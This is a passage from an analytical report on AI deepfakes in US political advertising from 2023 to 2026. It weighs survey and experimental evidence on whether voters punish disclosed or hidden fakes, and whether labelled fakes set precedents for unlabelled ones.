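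Researchers could also track copies of the labelled ad to measure how often its notice survived reposting, and ask viewers whether they saw the notice. Those two rates would replace the invented ones in the calculation above. A fourth group could see a notice identifying exactly which words the candidate never said. If only that notice prevented false beliefs, laws that require a general AI label would be requiring the wrong disclosure.

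## Who is punished: those who fake, or those who admit it?

A campaign deciding whether to label a fake will consider how much the label will hurt it, as well as what viewers will believe. If voters, reporters or courts punish hidden fakes much more severely than labelled ones, campaigns have a reason to label, and the norm that supporters of labelling hope for could sustain itself. If hidden fakes go unpunished, only scruples keep campaigns from using them. People who worry about erosion expect the penalty for hidden fakes to shrink as open ones become familiar, while supporters of labelling expect it to grow as audiences get used to seeing a notice.

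### Voters disapprove but do not desert the party

For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke surveyed more than 7,600 Americans between April and June 2024. They sorted campaigns' uses of AI into three categories. Operations covers tasks such as drafting text, answering volunteers and allocating resources. Outreach covers finding persuadable voters, testing messages and tailoring ads. Deception covers using AI to mislead, for instance by impersonating a candidate, making an undeclared deepfake, or running fake accounts that look like ordinary supporters (astroturfing).

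In the first study, 1,199 people each rated three uses from each category. For eight of the 15 uses, the table shows how many answers fell above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

| Use of AI | Category | Worrying | Violates norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astroturfing on social media | Deception | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfake promoting the candidate | Deception | 72% | 69% |
| Deepfake attacking an opponent | Deception | 72% | 68% |
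| Deceptive robocalls | Deception | 69% | 64% |
| Automated interactions | Operations | 68% | 64% |
| Optimizing ads | Outreach | 64% | 58% |
| Benign deepfake | Operations | 56% | 57% |
| Allocating resources | Operations | 50% | 48% |

People objected to deception significantly more than to the other two categories, but they also objected to much else. Over half the answers treated even a benign deepfake as a norm violation, only 11 points fewer than for a deepfake attacking an opponent. This is a problem for supporters of labelling, because their norm depends on voters treating honest and dishonest fakes very differently. However, a benign deepfake is not necessarily labelled, so the comparison is only suggestive.

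In the second study, an experiment, 1,985 people read about one of the three categories or about none. Those who read about deception were more worried than the other groups and more likely to see a norm violation. But they did not rate the parties significantly lower or think elections significantly less fair.

Jungherr and his co-authors then tested directly whether people like a party less when its candidates use AI deceptively. They told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents that Democratic candidates had done so, told others that Republican candidates had, and told a control group nothing. Democrats and Republicans both recognized a norm violation when the candidates came from their own party, yet they liked the party as much as the control group did. Independents and supporters of the opposing party did not like it any less either. Equivalence tests, which check whether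 a difference is too small to matter, ruled out any substantial change in all three groups.

Support for regulation did change. In the second study, 29 percent of the control group wanted a complete stop to the development and use of AI, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. In the third, Democrats became more likely to want a stop whichever party had deceived. The party that deceives therefore keeps its support, while any penalty falls on AI developers and on campaigns that use AI honestly. Even that penalty is uncertain, since Jungherr and colleagues point out that strong public concern about guns has not led Congress to act.

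This kind of disapproval does little to enforce a norm, because voters who think a deepfake is wrong may still vote, donate and volunteer for the campaign that made it. In a two-party system they may feel they have no choice. A Republican who dislikes the Talarico ad is unlikely to vote for Talarico because of it. Woolley and Trauthig similarly concluded from their interviews that the unwritten code on AI fails because breaking it has no consequences.

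However, the experiments may understate the penalty. Participants read a short description once, while a real scandal comes with video, days of news coverage and arguments with friends. They also rated parties, which most Americans made up their minds about long ago. An individual candidate, especially an obscure one, could lose support even if the party did not. Because all three studies date from 2024, they provide a baseline for measuring erosion but cannot show whether it has happened.

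### The backlash that campaigns expected

Expecting a penalty can restrain campaigns even if the penalty never comes. Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 people for *Promise and Peril*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, between October and December 2024, half before the US election and half after. They included political consultants and generative AI vendors who worked for both parties, along with people from the technology industry. Some spoke anonymously.

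Tim Harper, summarizing the findings in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), said the main restraint on harmful use in 2024 was "self-imposed and primarily due to norms". Campaign staff and consultants believed that voters would punish candidates who made deepfakes. He said this belief was now "crumbling" in both parties, and pointed to AI videos posted by the White House and President Trump, including some that denigrated protesters and political opponents. Some people, but not all, condemned the videos.

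If Harper and Jungherr are both right, campaigns in 2024 held back because they feared a penalty that was smaller than they thought, at least for parties. They could discover their mistake as soon as somebody published a prominent fake and wasn't punished for it.

This gives the erosion view a plausible mechanism, but the label matters little to it, because a campaign would learn at least as much from an unlabelled fake that went unpunished. Campaigns could also learn the opposite lesson, that fakes do get punished. Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York, posted a deepfake ad about his opponent Zohran Mamdani during the 2025 New York City mayoral race and soon deleted it, which suggests that his campaign still saw some risk in keeping it up.

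Twenty interviews can show what reasons people give, but not how common each reason is. Consultants have an interest in describing their profession as principled or at least prudent, and vendors in playing down the dangers of what they sell. The interviews also ended in December 2024, so they cannot cover a change in 2025. For that, Harper relies on public examples, which show only that provocative videos followed a quieter election, not that other campaigns saw the videos and stopped fearing voters.

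Fear of voters was one restraint, but companies' policies also helped to prevent harmful uses in 2024, according to the CDT's newsletter (2025). Jackson and Harper report that OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated the presidential candidates Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but Kennedy's came back after his campaign changed suppliers.

Repeated surveys of the profession are a better way to look for change. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports how 200 members of the American Association of Political Consultants in spring 2025, and 213 in March 2026, judged several hypothetical uses of AI. In one scenario, which closely resembles the Talarico ad without its added remarks, a campaign uses AI to make realistic audio of a candidate reading aloud a quotation that he really gave to a newspaper.

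| Use of AI | Unethical, 2025 | Unethical, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of a real printed quotation, disclosed | 46% | 40% |
| Audio of a real printed quotation, not disclosed | 84% | 76% |
| Invented voters' testimonials, disclosed | 73% | 69% |
| Invented voters' testimonials, not disclosed | 96% | 91% |

Condemnation fell for all four uses, as the erosion view would predict. But the samples are small, and only the declines for the two undisclosed uses are larger than chance would usually produce, and those only barely. The fact that all four fell together is little extra evidence, because the same people answered all four questions, so one unusually tolerant sample would lower condemnation on all of them. The AAPC concludes that growing use of AI has not changed what members consider ethical.

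In 2025, the share of consultants who condemned the hidden audio was 38 points higher than the share who condemned the disclosed audio. In 2026, the gap was still 36 points. Consultants had become much more used to AI by then, with the share using it every day rising from 34 to 57 percent, but they still thought that hiding it was far worse. That favours the supporters of labelling.

Consultants' ethical standards do not ensure that deceptive use is punished, however. One respondent, who had judged entries for an industry award, the Pollies, described submissions that used AI to falsify video of opposing candidates. The entrants were evidently not worried about what colleagues would think. Another respondent wanted fines or suspension from platforms, because otherwise the side "most ruthless in making stuff up" would have an unfair advantage.

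### The cost of admitting it

Candidates seem to be punished for labeling their AI ads. Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people ads for fictional county commission candidates. Some ads had the label that Michigan requires, which says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. Others had Florida's label, which says that all or part of the video came from generative AI, and the rest had no label. Brennen describes the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

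The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who used AI. The effect was small, partly because many viewers did not notice the label. It appeared when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party, probably because viewers already rated the other party's candidates so low that the ratings could not fall further. Losing support among its own party's voters is especially harmful to a campaign, since Brennen notes that ads rarely change which candidate people choose and matter more for turnout and fundraising among existing supporters.

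When attack ads had no label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. When the ads had one, viewers thought less of the attacker and no better or worse of the target, which surprised the researchers. A label may therefore hurt the sponsor without helping the person in the deepfake. Even the sponsor may avoid harm if it is a party committee or an outside group, because its name is not on the ballot.

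A more recent experiment by the charitable foundation of the consultants' association separated the effect of the label from the effect of AI itself. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the researchers made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate. One used no AI, and the other had the same script but an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Viewers saw one version, with or without a notice that AI had manipulated or generated the ad, and recorded their reactions from moment to moment. Approval dropped sharply when the notice appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Larger type reduced trust, and many viewers missed the notice when the type was small.

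The foundation belongs to an industry that would benefit from lighter rules, and the association's director of advocacy presented the results as a warning to legislators. Still, the results are consistent with Brennen's. They also give campaigns that must label their ads a good reason to make the label hard to read, as the Republican committee did for most of the Talarico ad.

Outside politics, the best evidence on how admitting AI use affects trust comes from *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. In its 13 experiments, people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in these experiments students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18 percent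 less when ads disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had checked it, did not eliminate the loss of trust.

In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to three doubts. People think that someone who uses AI is departing from the normal way of doing the job, putting in less effort, and producing work that does not reflect their own judgement. This may be why Jennifer Wexton could disclose her voice clone without apparent harm. She wrote every word herself and had an obvious reason for doing something unusual.

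These experiments mostly concern people who used AI to do their work, not to imitate somebody. They do show that disclosure itself can reduce trust, because the researchers controlled who disclosed. But trust fell even more when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user admitted it.

Readers do not always penalise disclosure. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), experts in machine learning gave research summaries higher ratings for trust and quality when the summaries disclosed a language model's involvement. When the experts did not know who had written a summary, they looked for telltale phrases instead of judging the science. Many of them favoured disclosure as a professional norm, so the ratings suggest that honesty can be rewarded in a community that expects it. But the study did not observe the community before it had that norm, so it cannot show that the norm caused the higher ratings.

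Results from commercial advertising are mixed. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research in which disclosure reduced ad click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, with a larger effect for handmade products. The experiment in TV Technology's *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* found no loss. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that the main studies of disclosure and trust used only American, Dutch and British participants.

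### When hiding pays

A disclosed fake costs its sponsor something every time, but a hidden one costs something only if somebody exposes it. Hiding the AI is therefore the better choice for a campaign that cares only about results whenever

chance of exposure × loss from exposure < loss from the label.

The table uses invented numbers to compare four choices. It assumes the fake wins the campaign 10,000 votes whether or not it has a label. If a label also made the fake less convincing, labelling would look even worse.

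| | Clear label | Faint label | Hidden, mild penalty | Hidden, severe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes gained from the fake | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Votes lost because of the label | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of exposure | – | – | 20% | 20% |
| Votes lost if exposed | – | – | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Expected loss | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| Net gain | 6,000 | 9,000 | 8,400 | 4,000 |

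Under the mild penalty, the campaign loses twice as much from exposure as from a clear label, but it still does better by hiding the AI. At a 20 percent chance of exposure, the loss from exposure would have to be more than five times the loss from the label for openness to be the better choice. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure hurts more than disclosure, but that alone does not make honesty the better strategy. They warn that lower trust after disclosure can "incentivize concealment" and penalize the people who comply.

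In this example, a campaign does best with the faint label, because it satisfies a disclosure rule and loses few votes. A severe penalty for hiding AI use would only push campaigns towards labels that hardly anyone reads, unless the rules also specified how large a label must be and how long it must be shown.

Schilke and Reimann think the penalty for disclosure may fade as AI becomes ordinary. That would help honest campaigns only if the penalty for exposure did not fade as quickly. If both penalties in the example were halved, a campaign would still lose fewer votes by hiding its use of AI (800, with a mild penalty for exposure) than by labeling it clearly (2,000).

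The law could impose the larger penalty that voters do not. By June 2026, more than 30 states had a law on AI in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). But FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) notes that many of these laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and that much of the legislation covers only content intended to harm a candidate. Most consultants in the AAPC survey knew about disclosure laws or proposals but had not changed how they worked. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, an article based on Schilke and Reimann's research, suggests that the threat of exposure can make people disclose if employers strictly enforce a disclosure rule, for example with AI detectors. Such enforcement would be harder in politics while detectors remain unreliable.

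### What voters said in 2026

FiftyPlusOne argues that AI ads may hurt the campaigns that run them, but the evidence it cites doesn't show that a campaign lost votes by running one, or that hiding the AI lost it more votes than disclosing it would have. It cites a March 2026 Marist University survey in which 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. That survey measures worry, which Jungherr and colleagues found does not always reduce support. It also cites the foundation's experiment with labels, which measures how viewers respond when they see a notice.

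FiftyPlusOne also speculates that many of these ads are not aimed at undecided voters. The AI videos that helped make Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, well known may have worked mainly by spreading among online influencers who already liked him, which can bring in money and followers. If so, distrust among the wider public would be only a minor deterrent. Jackson and Harper note that the campaigns with chatbot candidates in 2024 also received widespread media coverage, although they all lost.

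In a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research reported by October 2026, 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). The figure could be too low, because people who are still fooled don't know it, or too high, because some may have mistaken a genuine ad for a fake. It also doesn't distinguish ads without labels from ads whose labels people missed.

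The poll does suggest that discovery is fairly common, since people can report having been fooled only if they later found out or thought they did. But a voter who realizes that an ad was fake harms the sponsor only by withdrawing a vote or a donation, or by telling other people. The 43 percent figure is the share of voters with a grievance, and we can't tell from it whether any campaign suffered.

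### Measuring both penalties together

Participants rated individual candidates in the experiments on labels but parties in the one on deception, so subtracting one result from the other would be misleading. A better experiment would show everyone the same attack by the same candidate in one of three forms: a clearly labeled deepfake, an unlabeled deepfake, or an unlabeled deepfake followed by a news report exposing it. Participants would then say how they would vote and decide whether to give the candidate some real money.

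Comparing the first two groups would show how much support a candidate loses by labelling the ad, and comparing the last two would show how much the candidate loses if undisclosed AI is exposed. If labelling lost the candidate two points and exposure lost six, labelling would be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was above one in three. Researchers could estimate that chance by checking a random sample of political ads for undisclosed AI and counting how many of the fakes the press had already reported.

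Repeating the experiment at each election would show whether the penalty for exposure was falling or rising, especially among voters who had seen the most labelled fakes. If the penalty for labelling shrank while the penalty for exposure held steady, that would count in favour of open labelling. Researchers could also ask consultants each year how many votes they would expect to lose if a hidden deepfake came to light, which would directly measure the fear that Harper believes is disappearing.

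## Political advertising: did labelled fakes lead to unlabelled ones?

US campaigns offer the best chance of observing one use of deceptive AI set a precedent for others. The Republican National Committee (RNC), the party's governing body, published an attack video with an AI label in April 2023, and by October 2026 most of the AI ads that researchers could find had no label. We would expect this order of events if the erosion view were right. But sponsors may have changed their practice in two different ways. They may have stopped labelling their fakes, or they may have moved from making a fake politician recite his real words to inventing words for him. Each change needs its own evidence, because an invented speech can still carry a clear label.

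### From an imagined future to a faked embrace

The RNC released its video on the day President Biden announced he would run for re-election. It depicted an imagined second term, with migrants pouring across a river and troops outside a San Francisco closed by crime. Small white text in the upper left corner read "Built entirely with AI imagery", the Press Herald (2023) reported. The committee said it had never before used a video made entirely with AI, according to Engadget's *Republicans attack Biden with a fully AI-generated ad*. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, acknowledged that the RNC had been transparent but accused it of having "dragged the electorate into a new era of political advertising".

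Six weeks later, the campaign of Ron DeSantis, who was running against Donald Trump for the Republican nomination, posted a video with images of Trump hugging and kissing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. The images had no AI label. Boing Boing (2023), a blog openly hostile to DeSantis, noted that the caption was "Real Life Trump" and that about half the pictures in the collage were reportedly fake. Hany Farid thought it "particularly sneaky" to mix real and fake pictures, because the real ones made the others more believable, according to NDTV's *Is Trump Kissing Top US Scientist Dr Anthony Fauci?*

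The RNC's video came first, and DeSantis's staff very probably knew of it. But the DeSantis images showed a supposed past event, while the RNC's pictures showed 2025, which was still in the future, so nobody could mistake them for a record of something that had happened.

When critics objected, the DeSantis side cited fakes shared by Trump's team, not the RNC's. A person familiar with the operation told Semafor that the video was a social media post, not an ad, and asked why Trump's team had been "continuously posting fake images" of DeSantis. Trump had shared a video with AI voices, including Hitler's, that mocked the launch of DeSantis's campaign. His son had shared a clip that put DeSantis's face and voice into a scene from *The Office*.

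This is the clearest case of a campaign citing another's use to justify its own, but it did so only after the criticism began, so the excuse may not have been the motive. It also gives little support to the idea that labels set the precedent, because anything DeSantis's staff learned from Trump came from jokes. Reuters' *With apparently fake photos, DeSantis raises AI ante* found that Trump had mostly shared obvious fakes, such as DeSantis riding a rhinoceros, and that his team insisted memes were different from "deceitful fake images".

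The reaction also shows that the norm still had some force in 2023. J.D. Vance, then a senator, called the images "completely unacceptable", and Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene demanded their removal, as Bond (2023) reported for NPR. Both supported Trump, so they may have objected more to the attack on him than to the use of fake images.

Very little paid advertising followed the RNC's video, judging by the Wesleyan Media Project's total of less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 election cycle. A few campaigns did use AI openly in other ways, such as the chatbots that imitated candidates. But if the video made deceptive use more acceptable, hardly any advertisers acted on that for two years. That delay counts against a simple version of the erosion view, though spending totals would miss unpaid posts like the one from DeSantis's campaign.

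### Texas, where the exchange is easiest to follow

In October 2025, the NRSC, the Republicans' Senate campaign arm, published the next prominent labelled fake, a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Like the Talarico ad five months later, it put a politician's real words into a video he had never recorded.

By then, candidates in Texas were using AI against members of their own party. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads by candidates for high office in the March primaries. In mid-January, Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, posted an AI video of Senator John Cornyn, his Republican opponent, dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. The video ended with a notice in small type that the AI content was satire. On 21 January, Cornyn posted an AI video with no notice that showed another rival, Wesley Hunt, as a show dog. Reuters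 reported that Cornyn also answered Paxton with an AI ad in which Paxton drives a convertible with women identified as "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2".

This case is very strong on the first three precedent questions. Paxton's labelled video came first, Cornyn certainly knew of it because it attacked him, and he used a similar method. But the case fails on the fourth question, because Cornyn seems to have used AI in attacks before Paxton's video of him dancing. He had shared AI pictures of Democrats as monsters, including a "Halloween Special" that presumably dates from the previous October. Paxton may have provoked Cornyn's ad about mistresses, but retaliation doesn't show that the label on Paxton's video made Cornyn feel free to leave his own ad unlabelled.

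Other candidates in the same primaries did add labels, although Texas did not require them. They had the same tools and published within a few weeks of the candidates who did not label their fakes. Kat Wall, a Republican running for the state legislature, published a fake video of her opponent that ended with the narrator calling it "a parody using AI video tools". Her spokesperson told the Tribune that the campaign's safeguards included disclosure and a rule against making any point it could not document.

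### Labels and invented words

The table shows what sponsors disclosed and what they made up in ten cases.

| Date | Sponsor and subject | Notice of AI | What was made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | RNC, on Biden | Small text | Scenes from the future |
| June 2023 | DeSantis, on Trump | None | Embraces with Fauci |
| October 2025 | NRSC, on Schumer | Yes | Footage of him saying real words |
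| January 2026 | Paxton, on Cornyn | Small text at the end | A dance |
| January 2026 | Cornyn, on Hunt | None | Hunt as a show dog |
| March 2026 | NRSC, on Talarico | Small, mostly faint text | Footage and a few added remarks |
| By September 2026 | Bruce Blakeman, on Kathy Hochul | None | A conversation in a park |
| By October 2026 | Senate Leadership Fund, on Jon Ossoff | None | Beauty treatments |
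| By October 2026 | Front Line Action, on Abdul El-Sayed | Written and spoken | A family photograph and a board game |
| By October 2026 | Stacy Garrity, on Josh Shapiro | Inside the fake speech | A speech |

Some later political ads still carried labels. Front Line Action, an outside group in Michigan's Senate race, disclosed its use of AI in two ways, more than the RNC had done in 2023. In Pennsylvania, Republican candidate for governor Stacy Garrity ran an ad in which a fake Governor Shapiro announced that AI had created it, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). Viewers who hear and believe that line know the video is fake, but the disclosure is also part of the joke at Shapiro's expense.

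A sponsor that labelled its early fakes and then stopped would be better evidence of erosion. The closest case is Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. One of his ads included on-screen text saying that his campaign had asked AI what a truthful ad for Governor Hochul would look like, while another never mentioned AI. But Solender describes disclosure by Blakeman's campaign and its allies as inconsistent rather than declining. The NRSC kept labelling its ads, though it made the label on the Talarico ad easy to miss.

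There is more evidence, at least in Talarico's case, that ads moved from real words to invented ones. In March, the NRSC mostly used his own posts. In June, the conservative group Citizens for Sanity had a fake Talarico sing about "changing the gender of all your offspring", two days after he had told an interviewer that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Tuquero reports that the group's AI ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, and the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) put the cost of the campaign at six figures. Then Paxton, by now Talarico's general election opponent, released an ad in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented monologue about God being non-binary. Solender says which of several other ads disclosed the AI, but not whether this one did.

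Paxton's campaign must have known of the earlier ads against its opponent, and it used the same method, so imitation is plausible. However, campaigns elsewhere had invented speeches before the NRSC's Talarico ad appeared. In February 2026, according to Reuters, the Republican committee of Loudoun County, Virginia, made Governor Abigail Spanberger appear to say that she was "working hard to bring in commie socialist Marxism". Since a county party could already do this in February, Paxton's campaign hardly needed the NRSC's example in March.

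The defence of these ads did become broader. The NRSC's communications director told Reuters that Democrats were panicking at hearing "James Talarico's own words", which was true of most of the ad. Front Line Action said its ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and other records, but the ad shows a board game with cards that say "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". If a politician's record can justify any scene that a sponsor thinks captures it, sponsors are free to invent as well as quote. However, nothing indicates that Front Line Action borrowed its argument from the NRSC.

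### What the Wesleyan counts can show

In May, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count of AI ads for the midterms. It had found 33, 20 of which had first appeared since the beginning of April. It updated the list in September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) and in October in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives the October share of ads with labels and reports that the ads had run in 34 states.

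The share of ads with labels fell at each count. Subtracting each list from the next gives an even steeper fall among newly added ads, assuming no ads were dropped between counts.

| Count | Ads | Spending | Ads with labels | Newly added ads | Newly added ads with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 16 (48%) | – | – |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 51 (31%) | 131 | 35 (27%) |
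| October | 220 | $137 million | 59 or 60 (27%) | 56 | 8 or 9 (14–16%) |

Sponsors also spent more per ad on the unlabelled ads. In September, labelled ads made up 31 percent of the list but only 22 percent of the spending. The average was about $340,000 for a labelled ad and $550,000 for an unlabelled one.

The apparent move away from labels may reflect a change in how the researchers looked for ads, rather than a change in what campaigns did. In May, they relied on news reports, a search for labelled ads, and a watch for obvious deepfakes. Their staff had only just begun to check ads systematically for signs of AI. By September, the list also included ads that staff had flagged because of how they looked and that the team had then confirmed. These visual checks mostly add unlabelled ads, because the label search already finds labelled ones.

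This alone could produce a large fall. If the researchers find every ad with a label,

share with labels on the list = labelled ads ÷ (labelled ads + chance of spotting × unlabelled ads).

Suppose sponsors always label 20 of every 100 AI ads. Researchers who spot a quarter of the other 80 will list 20 ads with labels and 20 without, so half the listed ads are labelled. If the researchers get better and spot 45 of the 80, the labelled share drops to 31 percent, although no sponsor has changed its behaviour.

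The May list had 16 labelled ads and 17 unlabelled ones, while the ads added by September included 35 labelled and 96 unlabelled. If sponsors' habits stayed the same, the researchers must have become about 2.6 times as likely to spot an unlabelled ad. That seems quite possible, given how little checking they had done by May. For the ads added in October, they would need to have become about five or six times as likely to spot one as in May, which would mean they had caught no more than a fifth of the unlabelled ads in May. That is harder to believe but not impossible. The October figure also rests on only eight or nine labelled ads, so a few chance discoveries could change it a good deal.

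The mix of ads may also have changed. The September search looked for AI visuals of any kind. The project's Travis Ridout told Rogelberg about a wide increase in AI ads, which she explains range from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to a candidate's likeness. An unlabelled handshake deceives hardly anyone, and other AI ads are plainly metaphors. Axios reported, for example, that one candidate for governor in Georgia showed his opponent shovelling money into a furnace. The counts therefore cover ads that use AI without saying so, and only some of those are fakes that could mislead voters about a real person.

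Many of the state laws, however, apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before the election, a period that began in August or early September 2026. More of the later ads should therefore have needed labels, yet the ads added in October had the fewest. Some of those ads may have appeared earlier and come to light only in October, and some may have run where no law applied, but this mismatch is still the best reason to suspect that part of the decline is real.

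The total after the election reached $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups made 90 percent of the ads, according to Deck, who credits a report by Loreben Tuquero for the journalism institute Poynter. Those figures confirm the growth in AI advertising but don't show how many of the ads had labels. The $50 million difference from the October total may reflect ads found late as well as spending in the last three weeks.

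AI advertising increased enormously, and a change in search methods cannot fully explain the growth. Even if the project had missed 99 percent of the spending in 2024, the true figure would have been under $5 million. It remains uncertain whether labelling declined at the same time, and the counts cannot establish that labelled ads caused any of the unlabelled ones.

### The White House as an example

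By March 2026, the Trump White House had released scores of AI videos and memes, for purposes ranging from disparaging protesters to promoting the war with Iran. Reuters describes Republican campaigns as following the White House's lead. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Tuquero that it is "a really normalizing force" when the country's leader uses the technology.

The president's posts are a better candidate for a precedent than anything a party committee has done. Every campaign sees them, and Republican campaigns have good reason to think their voters like them. The erosion view predicts more imitation on the institution's own side, and Republican sponsors paid for 81 percent of the ads on the October list. Democratic sponsors paid for about six of the 33 ads in May (18 percent) and about 26 of the 220 in October (12 percent).

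That pattern is also some evidence against rivalry as the main cause. If campaigns adopt AI because they fear falling behind, Democrats should have been catching up. As of March, their national committees had not copied the NRSC's deepfakes. Some Democrats do use deepfakes, including Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who often mocks Trump with them. But after Mike Collins, a Republican hoping to challenge Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, published a deepfake in which Ossoff says he has only seen a farm on Instagram, Ossoff's campaign did not respond in kind. Days later, it told a newspaper that it would commit to not using deepfakes that fabricate opponents' words or actions.

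But the party gap has other possible causes. In the survey that Greenwood cites, Republican consultants were more likely than Democratic ones to use AI every day, and the share of all consultants who used it at least once a week rose from 59 to 83 percent in a year. Ridout attributes Republican voters' greater acceptance of AI to their leaders' support for the industry. The White House might therefore have increased that acceptance through its economic policy rather than its memes.

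None of the campaigns quoted in these reports named the White House as its reason. Collins's spokesperson said the campaign wanted to be "at the forefront" of new tactics and to get past the media. The others mostly cited their opponents' records, perhaps because "the president does it too" would sound like an admission. It is plausible that the White House influenced them, but the evidence is that their fakes came after its own and that they belong to the president's party.

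It would also be a different influence from the one in dispute, because the White House's example encourages AI imagery in political attacks whether or not it is labelled. If campaigns did copy the president, requiring party committees to label their fakes, or even to stop making them, would leave the more powerful example in place.

Most voters still disapproved. Greenwood reports that in a survey released in October 2026 by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. Eighty-four percent said the same about a campaign imitating its own candidate's voice. The expectation of punishment could still have weakened without those opinions changing, as in the Pittsburgh experiment on donations.

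### Where the law requires a label

State laws raise the question of whether labelling depends on norms at all or only on legal pressure. Solender reports that by October 2026, 27 states required some kind of disclosure and four others prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads. Greenwood counts 30 states with disclosure rules, and the difference probably comes from how each counts laws that combine bans with labels.

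The individual cases mostly fit the idea that state law affects whether AI ads are labelled. Michigan requires a label, and the ad against El-Sayed had two. Georgia does not require one, and the Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of unlabelled deepfakes of Ossoff having beauty treatments. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) reports that neither state requires disclosure and that AI ads have run there in contests from the US Senate to the Missouri House.

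New York is the obvious exception. In one of Blakeman's ads, AI versions of Hochul and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, walk through a park and make themselves look bad. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that the ad discloses in small text that Blakeman's campaign paid for it but doesn't disclose that it was made with AI, although state law requires it to. The state Democratic Party complained to the elections board in August, and articles about Blakeman's missing labels were still appearing in late September.

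Enforcement has been slow elsewhere too. Oregon's law got its first test when voters complained about ads by Jonathan Lockwood, who was running to unseat Congresswoman Janelle Bynum. One ad showed her and the governor with glowing red eyes, chasing frightened children. The secretary of state's office opened an investigation in July, after Lockwood had lost his primary. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) also notes that courts struck down California and Hawaii laws on political deepfakes on free speech grounds. A sponsor deciding whether to label an ad could reasonably conclude that leaving the label off would bring no penalty before election day.

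Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election. A bill that would have required labels at other times passed the Texas House in 2025 but died in the Senate, so most of the contest between Paxton, Cornyn and Talarico took place with no rule about labels. Zelly Martin of the University of Tampa told Tuquero that much of the damage will already have happened by the time the ban takes effect.

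Scott Brennen, who ran the experiments on disclosure laws described earlier, doubts that AI-specific laws are making much difference. He sees obviously fake political videos as a continuation of centuries of satire, though he told Michigan Public (2026) that the scale, speed and perhaps the realism are new. His doubt is reasonable about voters' opinions, but a law can still change what sponsors do. The difference between Michigan and Georgia is what we would expect if sponsors label ads when the law requires it. But the comparison covers only two groups in two races, and it doesn't show whether Front Line Action would have labelled its ad in Georgia.

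If most of the labels exist because the law requires them, both norm-based views are weaker. A campaign that adds a notice to comply with Michigan law does not show others that honesty is customary. An unlabelled ad in Georgia is not evidence that a custom has decayed, because there may never have been one.

Open use of AI fakes can be followed by stricter rules as well as by looser practice, and in South Korea the rules became stricter. In the 2022 presidential election, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used an AI version of Yoon, with his consent, to answer voters' questions, and told people what it was. The country later banned deepfakes in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. The ban would have covered Yoon's avatar as well as malicious fakes. As in the United States, the order of events is weak evidence of cause, since legislators had plenty of other reasons to worry about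 deepfakes by then. But anyone who treats the American sequence as proof that labelled fakes loosen standards would have to explain why the Korean one ended in a ban.

### Recounting the ads

The first step towards an answer would be to count again using one method throughout. Researchers could take a random sample of all political ads since 2023 and have two teams check each ad for AI, without telling them when it ran. The teams would look at copies with any AI label covered, so that it could not help them spot the AI. For each AI ad, they would then record whether it had a label, whether it showed a real person, and whether that person had said the words.

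Having two teams also makes it possible to estimate how many ads both missed. If one team finds 60 unlabelled AI ads, the other finds 50, and 30 of those are the same ads, the usual estimate of the total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100.

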